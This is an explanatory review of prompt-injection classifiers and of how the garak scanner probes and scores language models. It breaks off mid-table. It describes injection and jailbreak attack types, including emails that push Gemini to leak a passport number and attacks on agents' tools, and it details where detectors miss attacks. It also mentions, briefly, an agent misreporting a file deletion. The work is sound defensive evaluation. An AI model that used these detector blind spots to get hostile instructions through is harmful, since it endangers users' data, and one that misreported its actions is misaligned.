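Fomin writes in the summary that the activation classifier beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at the same false positive rate, but the detailed results show the opposite. With its threshold raised to match Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, Fomin's classifier caught 20.5% of indirect injections, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. At Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%, Fomin's classifier caught 60.4% and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. A busy service might prefer Prompt Guard 2, even though it misses most indirect injections.

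When a general-purpose language model was asked to judge the prompts, its results depended on how the question was worded. Across four wordings, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. With the wording that caught 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

### Confidence in missed attacks

An application may treat a very low score as good evidence that a text is safe. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether that is reasonable for ProtectAI's classifier and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's dataset, then kept it fixed for every other test. The indirect injections came from BIPIA. Some added harmful content, such as a scam, while others only changed how the model did its task, such as by making it answer in another language.

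| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Indirect injections missed, harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Indirect injections missed, changed task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

Biswas measured confidence as one minus the attack score, averaged over the missed attacks. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure, even though the share of attacks missed varied from about 1% to 97%.

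That finding is weaker than it sounds because the thresholds were so low. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed had a score below 0.004 and a confidence above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this but adds that most missed attacks scored well below the threshold.

The scores of all the attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the 150 injections that changed the task an average score of about 0.003, so at a threshold of 0.5 it could have caught at most one of them. ProtectAI's average was about 0.15. Some of Prompt Guard 2's misses may lie outside its scope, since Meta designed it to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. But it would still be a mistake for an application to treat a low score as "safe".

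A standard calibration check can fail to reveal this because it compares scores with the actual share of attacks over all the data, and harmless items usually dominate. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on injections with harmful content, the error was only 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 items were attacks, so a useless classifier that scored every item zero would have had an overall error of just 0.072.

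Different thresholds would not have made these classifiers reliable. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI's classifier missed 98% to 99% of the indirect injections. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% of the injections with harmful content and 96% of the others. On injections that changed the task, the three AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.63, so the classifiers ranked attacks little better than chance, or worse than chance.

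The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, asked whether each text contained an injection, missed 80.5% of the task-changing injections at its fixed threshold. But its AUC was 0.909, which means it usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. A developer with labelled documents from the application could find a better threshold for Qwen, but would gain little by doing so for the three classifiers. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer wouldn't solve the problem either, because most of the missed attacks weren't among them.

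Biswas also tested whether the injections that the classifiers missed could do damage. About two in five of the indirect injections worked on two small open models, and the missed ones worked about as often as the ones the classifiers caught.

All the indirect attacks came from one source, and the median text was only 19 tokens long. The study therefore provides little evidence about long reports or web pages.

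### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested several ways of detecting indirect injections in emails that Gemini was summarising (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The attacks tried to make Gemini send the user's passport number to an attacker. Three automated methods generated the attacks, but none adapted them to the defence in the tests below. To measure false positives, the team combined 1,000 spam emails containing no injections with ten user requests.

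The first defence was a separate classifier, in most experiments ShieldGemma, which Google had built to detect harmful content. The second was self-reflection, in which Gemini itself judged whether the text contained an injection. The third was a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The ranges below cover the three attack methods.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash: attacks caught | False positive rate | Gemini 1.5 Pro: attacks caught | False positive rate |
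|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 63.6–89.0% | 82.1% | 95.7–97.6% | 31.1% |
| Self-reflection | 65.1–88.4% | 0% | 98.7–100% | 2% |
| Perplexity filter | 0–75% | 1% | 0–68.8% | 1% |

In the Flash test, ShieldGemma, the separate classifier, flagged the harmless emails more often than the attacks from two of the three methods. Shi and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the spam because it resembled the harmful content in ShieldGemma's training data. In another of their experiments, which used a smaller open model and genuine emails, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the results suggest that the choice of harmless examples can determine whether a classifier looks usable.

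Self-reflection did much better, but its catch rate varied from 22.8% to 81.6% depending on which of three descriptions of prompt injection was used. The perplexity filter caught only the attacks that contained strings of random-looking tokens, and none of those written in ordinary language.

These experiments used an early version of Gemini 1.5, and Shi and colleagues found that results on Gemini 2.0 were often the opposite. Their best defence on Gemini 2.0 was a classifier that received only the user's request and the action Gemini proposed, without the email, and judged whether the action plausibly followed from the request. For example, sending an email would not plausibly follow from a request for a summary. With this classifier, at most 0.4% of the fixed attacks succeeded.

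This design doesn't have to judge from an instruction's wording whether its source has authority. It can still miss an attack whose action resembles what the user requested, and it might block an unusual but legitimate action. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it blocked legitimate actions, which a developer would need to know in addition to its low attack success rate.

Shi et al. and Biswas both found that attackers who adapt to a filter can do much better than fixed test sets suggest. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can separate every harmful prompt from harmless ones.

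### NotInject, an early test of false alarms

Prompt classifiers can also flag a harmless prompt because it contains words that are common in attacks. For example, they may flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test for this problem with 339 harmless prompts.

They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people reviewed them.

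Every prompt in this test is harmless, so any flag is a false alarm. Four open-source classifiers, including deepset's, ProtectAI's and Meta's first Prompt Guard, each flagged more than 40% of the prompts. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer but missed more attacks in the other tests. Using low thresholds, Biswas later found false-alarm rates of 46% for ProtectAI's classifier and 19% and 13% for the two versions of Prompt Guard 2.

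General safety models now do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports the share of prompts that each one flagged:

| | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% |

These models mainly detect harmful content, and NotInject contains none. Their low false-positive rates don't show that they can tell an injection from a harmless sentence with similar words, because a model that never flagged injections would also do well.

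Li and Liu trained their own classifier, InjecGuard, to make fewer of these mistakes. After an initial round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples containing flagged tokens, then added them to the training data. InjecGuard reached an average accuracy of over 83% across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject.

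However, Li and Liu made the extra training examples in much the same way as the NotInject test set. The same model wrote both, building sentences around one, two or three suspicious words or tokens. InjecGuard wasn't trained on NotInject itself, but it may have learned to recognise that style of sentence. A better test would use harmless prompts from a different source.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim ran that kind of test in PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026. They trained three classifiers on 27,093 prompts: a logistic regression on word frequencies and fine-tuned versions of the encoders DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They also tested four released classifiers, two for injections (ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI) and two that they classed as broader safety tools (Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B).

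Besides an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts, PIDS-Bench has five stress sets:

| Stress set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | 1,472 | Prompts about security, system prompts or model behaviour |
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Attacks with altered characters |
| Attack types | 2,297 | Six kinds of injection, with harmless prompts for comparison |
| New subject areas | 2,000 | Attacks and harmless text about medicine, law, finance and code |
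| New formats | 1,998 | Reformatted attacks and harmless prompts |

Shire and Kim took 872 of the harmless look-alikes from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing them by topic and not by whether any classifier had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves in eight groups, such as security education and harmless fiction. To check the labels, two people independently reviewed 200 of the prompts and agreed on 199 about whether they were harmless, so wrong labels can't explain the high false positive rates that follow.

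| | F1, ordinary test | Outside look-alikes flagged | Written look-alikes flagged | Harmless prompts in new formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
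| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but it flagged nearly a third of the outside look-alikes. The first three classifiers had an advantage in F1 because they were trained on data from the same sources as the ordinary test. The released classifiers ran at their default settings.

Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes this over-blocking, since the classifiers they trained flagged more look-alikes than the two broader tools did. ProtectAI's results count against this explanation. It is also an injection classifier, yet it flagged the smallest share of outside look-alikes, and it caught more than twice as many attacks in the ordinary test as Prompt Guard 2.

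#### Why a different threshold doesn't help

Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three classifiers they trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the outside look-alikes. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The best single run, with DistilBERT, reached 12.3%.

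The false alarms score well above the threshold. In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the harmless look-alikes scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring look-alikes through would also let through many real attacks. Recalibration made the scores more accurate as probabilities but didn't change the order of the prompts, so it couldn't separate these look-alikes from the attacks.

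This limit applies to the classifiers that Shire and Kim trained. They did not search ProtectAI's thresholds for the same combination, but they retuned its threshold for the best F1 on their validation data. This raised its F1 on the ordinary test only to 0.929 and increased the share of all look-alikes it flagged from 21.6% to 32.2%.

The word-frequency model shows most clearly what goes wrong, because its weights are easy to read. Words such as "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines" raised a prompt's score, but they are also common in harmless questions about AI. For example, a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking scored 0.85. A simple set of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless look-alikes.

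Vocabulary is only part of the explanation. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the outside look-alikes that had an instruction-like structure, such as asking the model to play a role, compared with 24.7% of the rest. The source of the prompt had a smaller, separate effect. Shire and Kim couldn't directly inspect why DeBERTa flagged a prompt, so it may not rely on the same words as the simpler model.

#### New subjects and formats

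DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in medical, legal and financial text, but only 43.5% of those in text about code, where the word-frequency model caught 91.6%. A developer who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks, because DistilBERT flagged only 2.9% of the harmless code. In legal text, it flagged 25.4% of the harmless examples, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

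DeBERTa raised many false alarms on the new formats, flagging 71.9% of harmless prompts wrapped in JSON, a data format that tools often return, and 79.6% of those surrounded by extra text. These results suggest that formatting can make existing mistakes worse. They don't show that the classifier would flag most tool output, because the prompts started as look-alikes, which were already difficult.

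The other two stress sets were easier. DistilBERT and DeBERTa caught about 99% of the disguised attacks and at least 95% of every attack type. But the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, and many of the attacks came from the same sources as the training data, so these results aren't strong evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

#### Extra training on harmless examples

A natural remedy is to train the classifier on more harmless prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts to the training data, none of them from the test, and retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa.

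| Look-alikes flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, from outside | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written by the researchers | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, from outside | 46.1% | 39.0% |

With the extra examples, false alarms almost disappeared on the researchers' own prompts, which were similar in style to those examples, but the examples barely helped with the outside prompts. DistilBERT's improvement could have been chance, since it varied so much across the five runs. Changing the number of examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to results on the outside prompts.

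The classifiers may have learned what the added examples looked like but not the difference between discussing an attack and making one. This would be similar to the dataset shortcuts in Fomin's study. The possibility also casts doubt on InjecGuard's good result on NotInject. Adding examples from the same public sources as the outside prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test that.

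#### What the rates mean for ordinary traffic

Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their difficult subject matter, so the 31.4% is not an estimate of everyday false alarms. Among the outside prompts alone, DeBERTa's rate varied from 4.7% in one collection to 37.0% in another. The effect on an application depends on how many of its users write such prompts.

If 2% of an application's harmless requests resembled the outside look-alikes and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa would flag about 1.8% of all harmless requests, up from 1.2% with no look-alikes. If half of the harmless requests at a security company's help desk resembled the look-alikes, it would flag about 16% of the desk's harmless requests. These figures are only illustrations, since even the ordinary test prompts were mostly reworded text from public datasets.

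## How garak scans a model and scores it

Developers can test an application and its filters before release with garak, a free scanner that NVIDIA maintains. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the scanner to Nmap, which security teams use to send packets to a network and analyse the responses. Version 0.18.0, the current release in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

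### One scan from start to finish

Suppose the developers of the flat-hunting assistant want to know whether it obeys planted instructions. They first choose a generator, the component that connects garak to the system under test. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* explains that the generator handles tasks such as logging in and managing the connection. It can connect to a model on the developers' computer, a commercial API or the complete application with its filters and tools. The target doesn't have to be a language model, as long as it takes a prompt and returns text.

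A component called a harness then runs the scan. By default, garak pairs each probe with the detectors that the probe's author chose, usually one main detector and sometimes a few extras. garak's *Managing it* describes another harness that pairs every selected probe with every detector. This might reveal unexpected failures, but many pairings would make little sense, such as checking replies to an insult for invented software packages.

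Each probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a scan can include thousands of them. Developers can turn on buffs, which change the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing them, translating them or putting them in lower case. A buff shows whether a model that resists one wording also resists others.

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects several responses to each prompt, five by default. In December 2024 the default was ten, according to an earlier version of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Collecting fewer responses takes less compute but makes rare failures easier to miss. If a model fails in 10% of its responses to a prompt, ten responses have a 65% chance of including a failure and five have a 41% chance.

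A detector gives each response a score, and an evaluator converts the scores into hits (successful attacks) and passes. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the default evaluator counts a score of 0.5 or more as a hit. garak leaves out responses it can't score, so developers should check how many it left out before trusting a hit or pass rate.

At the end of a scan, garak produces a summary that opens in a web browser, a log of the hits and a report file. The report file contains every prompt, response and score, along with the model's settings. An auditor can reread the responses and correct the verdicts without repeating the scan.

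### What the probes look for

The probes cover many more kinds of failure than the filters in the earlier sections:

| Kind of failure | What the probes test |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Whether role play, rewording or gradual pressure gets the model to break its safety rules |
| Prompt injection | Whether the model obeys unauthorised instructions in a message, a document or encoded text |
| Data leakage | Whether the model reveals its system prompt, personal data or text from its training |
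| Harmful content | Whether the model produces toxic text, slurs or malicious code |
| False information | Whether the model supports false claims or recommends software packages that don't exist |
| Attacks on other software | Whether the model's output could harm the program that displays or processes it |
| Agents, images and audio | Whether attacks work through an agent's tools, or when they arrive as a picture or a recording |

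NVIDIA's December 2024 list of garak probes had no entries for agents, images or audio. Version 0.12.0 added audio probes in July 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025).

Some of these failures would get past most filters. An invented package name isn't hateful or violent and doesn't contain an instruction, so neither a moderation API nor an injection classifier is likely to flag it.

A developer can group the results by several outside lists of risks, including the top ten for language models from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Derczynski and colleagues point out that different groupings concentrate the failures in different categories. The same scan can therefore appear to show one serious weakness or several mild ones.

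A model can also pass a test because it isn't capable enough for the attack to work. In NVIDIA's example, an older and weaker GPT-3 model does much better than ChatGPT on attacks written in encoded text, probably because it couldn't decode most of them. A pass means only that the detector didn't find the failure, so the model may not have recognised the attack.

### Fixed and adaptive probes

Many probes send a fixed list of prompts. This makes scans easy to repeat, but the prompts are public, so developers can train a model or filter on them. For example, Galinkin and Sablotny trained their jailbreak filter partly on attacks that garak had generated. An application using that filter might do better in a garak scan than against attacks unlike those in the filter's training data.

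Adaptive probes choose each new prompt based on the target's earlier responses. Derczynski and colleagues built an early adaptive probe by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which human testers had got a chatbot to respond badly. The trained model took the target's latest reply and generated a new message meant to provoke toxic language. Each conversation with the target had five exchanges. A separate classifier, trained on online comments released by Jigsaw, scored the target's responses, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic.

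| Target model | Toxic responses |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The test was small. The paper gives the number of conversations per model as ten in one place and twenty in another, which would give 50 or 100 responses, but neither total can produce a rate of 2.9%. Six of the seven rates match whole numbers out of 105 responses, or 21 conversations. If that total is right, GPT-4 gave three toxic responses and GPT-3.5 gave one, so the test is no evidence that GPT-4 was worse. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 is much harder to explain by chance.

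Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for models from the company Cohere, because its API rejected the prompts as too toxic.

The attacker's training data was also out of date. Anthropic had published it in 2022, and other developers had used it to teach their models what to avoid. garak therefore saves successful attacks from its own scans so users can retrain the attacker on them.

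A newer probe tests agents that use tools. garak uses a second language model, gpt-oss-120b by default, as the attacker. That model examines each of the agent's tools for weaknesses, writes an attack and revises it if it fails. It makes up to five attempts per tool and stops when one succeeds. The result depends on the attacking model as well as the target, because a more capable attacker may succeed where a weaker one fails. The probe is off by default, so a standard scan of an agent doesn't include it.

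### How detectors reach a verdict

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that an attack success rate depends on the detector as well as the model. garak's detectors range from simple text searches to language models.

The simplest detectors match strings. In one family of injection tests, the prompt instructs the model to print a particular phrase, and garak searches the response for it. This is fairly reliable because the phrase rarely appears by accident, although garak would also flag a model that quoted the phrase while refusing. Derczynski and colleagues warn that such detectors find only the known problem they were written for.

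String matching is less reliable for refusals, because there are many ways to refuse. One of garak's detectors has a list of phrases from ChatGPT's refusals and counts a response as a hit if it contains none of them. It therefore counts a refusal in different words as a hit, and it passes a response that apologises with a listed phrase and then gives the harmful answer.

To detect refusals, garak also has a classifier, a version of the encoder ModernBERT trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It should handle unfamiliar wording better than the phrase list, but it may lose accuracy on responses unlike its training data, as the prompt classifiers did. Both detectors look only for refusals, so they can flag other harmless responses. If a model misunderstands a request for malicious code and explains what malware is, it hasn't refused, so both should report a hit.

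Other detectors check responses against reference data. For example, when a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code, so garak looks up recommended packages in saved copies of public registries. The copies for Dart, Perl and Raku date from August 2025, but those for Python, JavaScript and Ruby date from October 2024. If a model recommends a real Python package first released in 2026, the detector will wrongly count it as invented.

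An old model can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose it invents a package name, and someone registers that name before garak saves its copy of the registry. The detector checks only whether the package exists, not whether it is safe, so it passes the response even if an attacker registered the name to exploit the model's error.

Garak also uses trained classifiers to detect failures that have no fixed wording, such as toxicity and support for false claims. For the agent probe, it asks a language model to judge whether each response shows that an attack on a tool succeeded. Because this judge relies on the conversation, it could be wrong if an agent claims to have deleted a file but hasn't, or deletes one without mentioning it.

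### From hits to an attack success rate

Suppose a probe sends 40 prompts to the flat-hunting assistant and collects five responses to each. If 40 of the 200 responses are hits, the attack success rate is 20% and the pass rate is 80%.

That figure doesn't show how the hits are distributed. Each of the 40 prompts might have succeeded once in five tries, or eight prompts might have succeeded every time and the other 32 never. In the first case, an attacker can get through with any of the prompts by trying again. garak's *Reporting* introduces a second measure for this reason, called hit@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* tries with the same prompt succeeds. For a prompt with *n* responses, of which *h* are hits, the standard formula is

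hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *h*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only passes. garak averages the result over all the prompts:

| | One hit per prompt | Eight prompts always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| hit@1 | 20% | 20% |
| hit@2 | 40% | 20% |
| hit@5 | 100% | 20% |

By default, garak reports hit@1 and hit@n, where n is the number of responses per prompt, here five. A scan with ten responses per prompt would report hit@10 instead of hit@5, and that score would usually be higher for the same model.

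When it has at least 30 responses, garak also reports a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of the results, putting each result back before drawing the next, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

If the 200 responses were independent, the interval would run from about 14% to 26%. But responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. In the case where eight prompts always succeed, the scan effectively has only 40 independent results, and the interval should run from about 8% to 32%. The documentation doesn't specify whether the sampling keeps responses to the same prompt together. If they are sampled separately, many of the intervals are too narrow.

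The detector's mistakes can matter even more. If a detector has recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*, the usual correction is

true attack success rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, a reported attack success rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of 12.5%. garak adjusts its confidence interval for these errors when it has measurements of them. Otherwise, it treats the detector as perfect.

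### Comparison with other models

It is hard to tell from a pass rate alone whether a model is unusually weak or the test is unusually hard. garak therefore runs the same probes on a reference set of other models and calculates a Z-score:

Z = (pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the reference models' pass rates vary. If the assistant's pass rate is 0.80, the reference average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then Z = +1. The assistant is one standard deviation better than average, which would put it ahead of about 84% of models if the scores followed a bell curve.

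The table below adds three more invented cases:

| | Pass rate | Reference average | Standard deviation | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | +1.0 |
| A test that nearly every model fails | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +1.5 |
| A test that nearly every model passes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −2.5 |
| The assistant, with a newer reference set | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.5 |

The model in the second row has the best Z-score, even though 65% of the attacks on it succeed, because the other models do even worse. That might help a developer choose between models, but the chosen model would still be vulnerable to most of these attacks. In the third row, a model that resists 93% of attacks has a very poor Z-score because the other models resist nearly all of them. The last row shows that a model's Z-score can fall even when the model hasn't changed.

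A model's Z-score depends on the reference set. According to garak's *Calibration*, the project looks for recent models in three size classes, from one billion parameters to more than 100 billion, and takes no more than two from any provider. It prefers models with open weights because they are easier to test. A commercial model's Z-score therefore mostly compares it with open models. Replacing the reference models often would keep the comparison current but make successive scans harder to compare.

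Sometimes all the reference models get the same pass rate, so their standard deviation is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, garak sets a minimum standard deviation. The size of the Z-score then depends on the minimum the project chose.

### Tiers and the single score

garak grades each pass rate and each Z-score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For Z-scores, the middle 10% of models count as average, the bottom 15% as terrible and the top 15% as great. garak also sorts the probes into tiers, so that users know which results deserve the most attention:

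| Tier | What a low result means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A low pass rate or Z-score may be a problem | Some jailbreaks, attacks on other software |
| 2 | A low Z-score may be a problem | Malicious code, repeating training text |
| 3 | It depends on the application | Encoded text |
| 9 | Usually safe to ignore | Duplicate or outdated probes |

Probes rank higher if they reveal a security risk, if the conditions for exploiting it are common, or if they test resistance to attack. For example, garak's probe for invented Dart packages is in the top tier. Offensive language doesn't count as a security problem in this scheme, so a company that runs a chatbot for children would need to set its own priorities.

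A "low" result means a pass rate below 40% or a Z-score below −0.125. The assistant's pass rate of 80% and Z-score of +1 are well above both thresholds. But the documentation also suggests a stricter reading for complete applications, where any pass rate below 100% on a tier 1 probe may indicate a weakness that attackers can exploit now or later. The stricter reading makes more sense for an assistant that can send emails or sign contracts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

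Users who want a single number can combine the grades. The method in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* first takes each pair of a probe and a detector and keeps the lower of its two grades. A strong Z-score therefore can't hide a very low pass rate. It then calculates the harmonic mean of the grades in tier 1 and in tier 2, which for *n* grades is

*H* = *n* / (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ)

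Low grades pull this down further than they would an ordinary average. Tier 1 then counts twice as much as tier 2:

score = (2*H*₁ + *H*₂) / 3

Suppose the tier 1 grades are 5, 5 and 2, and the tier 2 grades are 4 and 4. *H*₁ is 3.33, lower than the ordinary average of 4. *H*₂ is 4, and the final score is 3.6.

Even so, the score can obscure a serious failure when most other results are good. If a model gets the worst grade on one of 20 tier 1 pairs and the best grade on everything else, it scores 4.4 out of 5, though an attacker might need only that one failure. The documentation tells users never to rely on the score instead of the full report, calling this "a security risk - without exceptions".

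The score leaves out tier 3, which includes the adaptive probe for agents, so an agent could fail that probe badly without affecting its score.

Scores are comparable only between scans that use the same version of garak and the same settings, and garak prints a checksum to help users check this. The project expects a model's score to fall with newer versions, so a drop after an upgrade doesn't mean the model has become less safe.

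### How the project grades its detectors

The project tests detectors on responses that already have labels. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that the labels come from a mixture of people and language models, and that the project ranks detectors by their F1 for finding hits:

| Grade | F1 |
|---|---|
| Excellent | above 0.8 |
| Good | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
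| Poor | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Critical | 0.2 or below |

An "excellent" detector can still greatly overstate how often a safe model fails. Suppose the test set contains 100 hits and 100 passes, and a detector catches 90 of the hits but also flags 30 of the passes. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 0.82. On a model that never fails, this detector will flag about 30% of the responses, and without a correction garak will report that as the attack success rate. For a fairly safe model, the false positive rate is more informative than the F1.

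garak also calculates confidence intervals for F1 when there are at least 50 labelled responses. It draws 10,000 bootstrap samples, taking hits and passes separately so that their proportions stay the same. The intervals show how much the F1 might vary with a different sample of the same kind. They can't reveal errors in the labels, and if the language models that helped with the labelling share a detector's blind spots, its F1 will be too high.

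The project stores the scores in detector_metrics_summary.json. The numbers in the documentation are placeholders that show the file's layout, so users need to check the file before relying on a detector. The file omits some detectors because the project hasn't tested them all. A detector that searches for one phrase may detect it perfectly and still get a low F1, because many successful attacks don't produce the phrase.

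All this is an improvement on 2024, when Derczynski and colleagues described measurements of detector performance as fragile. They thought precise results might require new labels for every model, because each new model phrases its responses differently. That problem remains, so a detector may have a lower F1 on responses from this year's models than on those from last year's.

### What counts as a failure

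Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy can't fail. They say that getting offensive text out of such a model may be "bad form" but isn't a security issue. An ordinary probe applies the same definition of failure to every application, so garak can record hits against an assistant for crime writers when it produces the text it was built to produce.

The project addresses this with context-aware scanning, which garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. It starts from a catalogue of possible model behaviours in four branches: chat, tasks, safety and "meta". A policy can mark each behaviour as allowed, forbidden or neither. Forbidding a group, such as toxicity, also forbids the specific behaviours in that group unless the policy lists them separately.

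The method separates an attack's technique, such as role play, from its intent, the behaviour the attacker wants. An ordinary probe has a fixed intent. If a role-play probe succeeds, the developer can't tell whether the model is weak against role play in general or only for that intent. An intent-based probe tries one technique with many intents and uses a suitable detector for each. The report shows the results as a grid. For example, a developer might learn that role play rarely gets hate speech from the model but often gets software licence keys.

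A scan also needs a baseline of how the model behaves without an attack. If a model fulfils 70% of plain requests for some behaviour and 72% of the same requests in role play, the role play has made almost no difference, and an attack success rate of 72% would be misleading. garak's term for this baseline is the model's observed policy. A model that writes hate speech on request has an observed policy that permits hate speech, even if its operator doesn't want it to. Developers can write down their own policy and have the software list how the observed policy differs from it.

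The catalogue doesn't cover every behaviour, and the project doesn't yet have tests for all the behaviours listed. Unless developers choose specific intents, an intent-based scan covers the whole safety branch, so they have to work out which results matter for their application.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Nobody can list every way a language model might fail, so no scan is complete. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to support human testers, who can follow up on the weaknesses it finds and think of attacks it lacks. If a model passes all 190 or so probes, the developer knows only that it resisted those prompts in that run.

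They also consider it "pointless" to use the results as a benchmark, partly because users configure each scan differently and partly because the seriousness of a failure depends on the application. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, since the scores have no common scale. A pass rate of 90% on one probe and 70% on another doesn't show that the model is better at resisting the first kind of attack, because the first probe may have easier prompts. The Z-scores and the single score look like benchmark results, and people will probably quote them that way, but these scores are most useful for comparing two versions of the same application under identical settings.

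The 2024 paper lists English-only probes as another limit, but this has partly changed. According to garak's *Translation Support*, users can now translate the prompts and the keywords that some detectors search for. Most of the trained classifiers still work in English, so garak has to translate the model's responses back before the classifiers can score them. A bad translation in either direction can change the result. A mistranslated attack may fail because it no longer makes sense, and a slur may become a milder word when translated back into English. Like machine-translated training data, translated prompts miss whatever exists only in the other language.

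Derczynski and colleagues excluded problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls or the execution of unsafe code. garak can now scan complete applications and has probes for agents and for attacks on other software, but its detectors still examine only the responses. The detectors can show that a model wrote a harmful command, but a developer needs other security tests to find out whether the application would run it, and with whose permissions.

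## Experiments on whether scanners judge attacks correctly

The usual correction for a detector's mistakes works back from the reported attack success rate to the true one. The same formula, turned around, shows how far off an uncorrected rate can be. Let *p* be the share of attacks that truly succeed, *s* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The detector catches a share *s* of the successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, so on average

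reported rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed, and the detector flags 63% of the successful attacks and 10% of the failed ones. The scanner then reports a success rate of 15.3% (6.3% true positives plus 9% false positives), and nearly three fifths of its hits are false.

| True success rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
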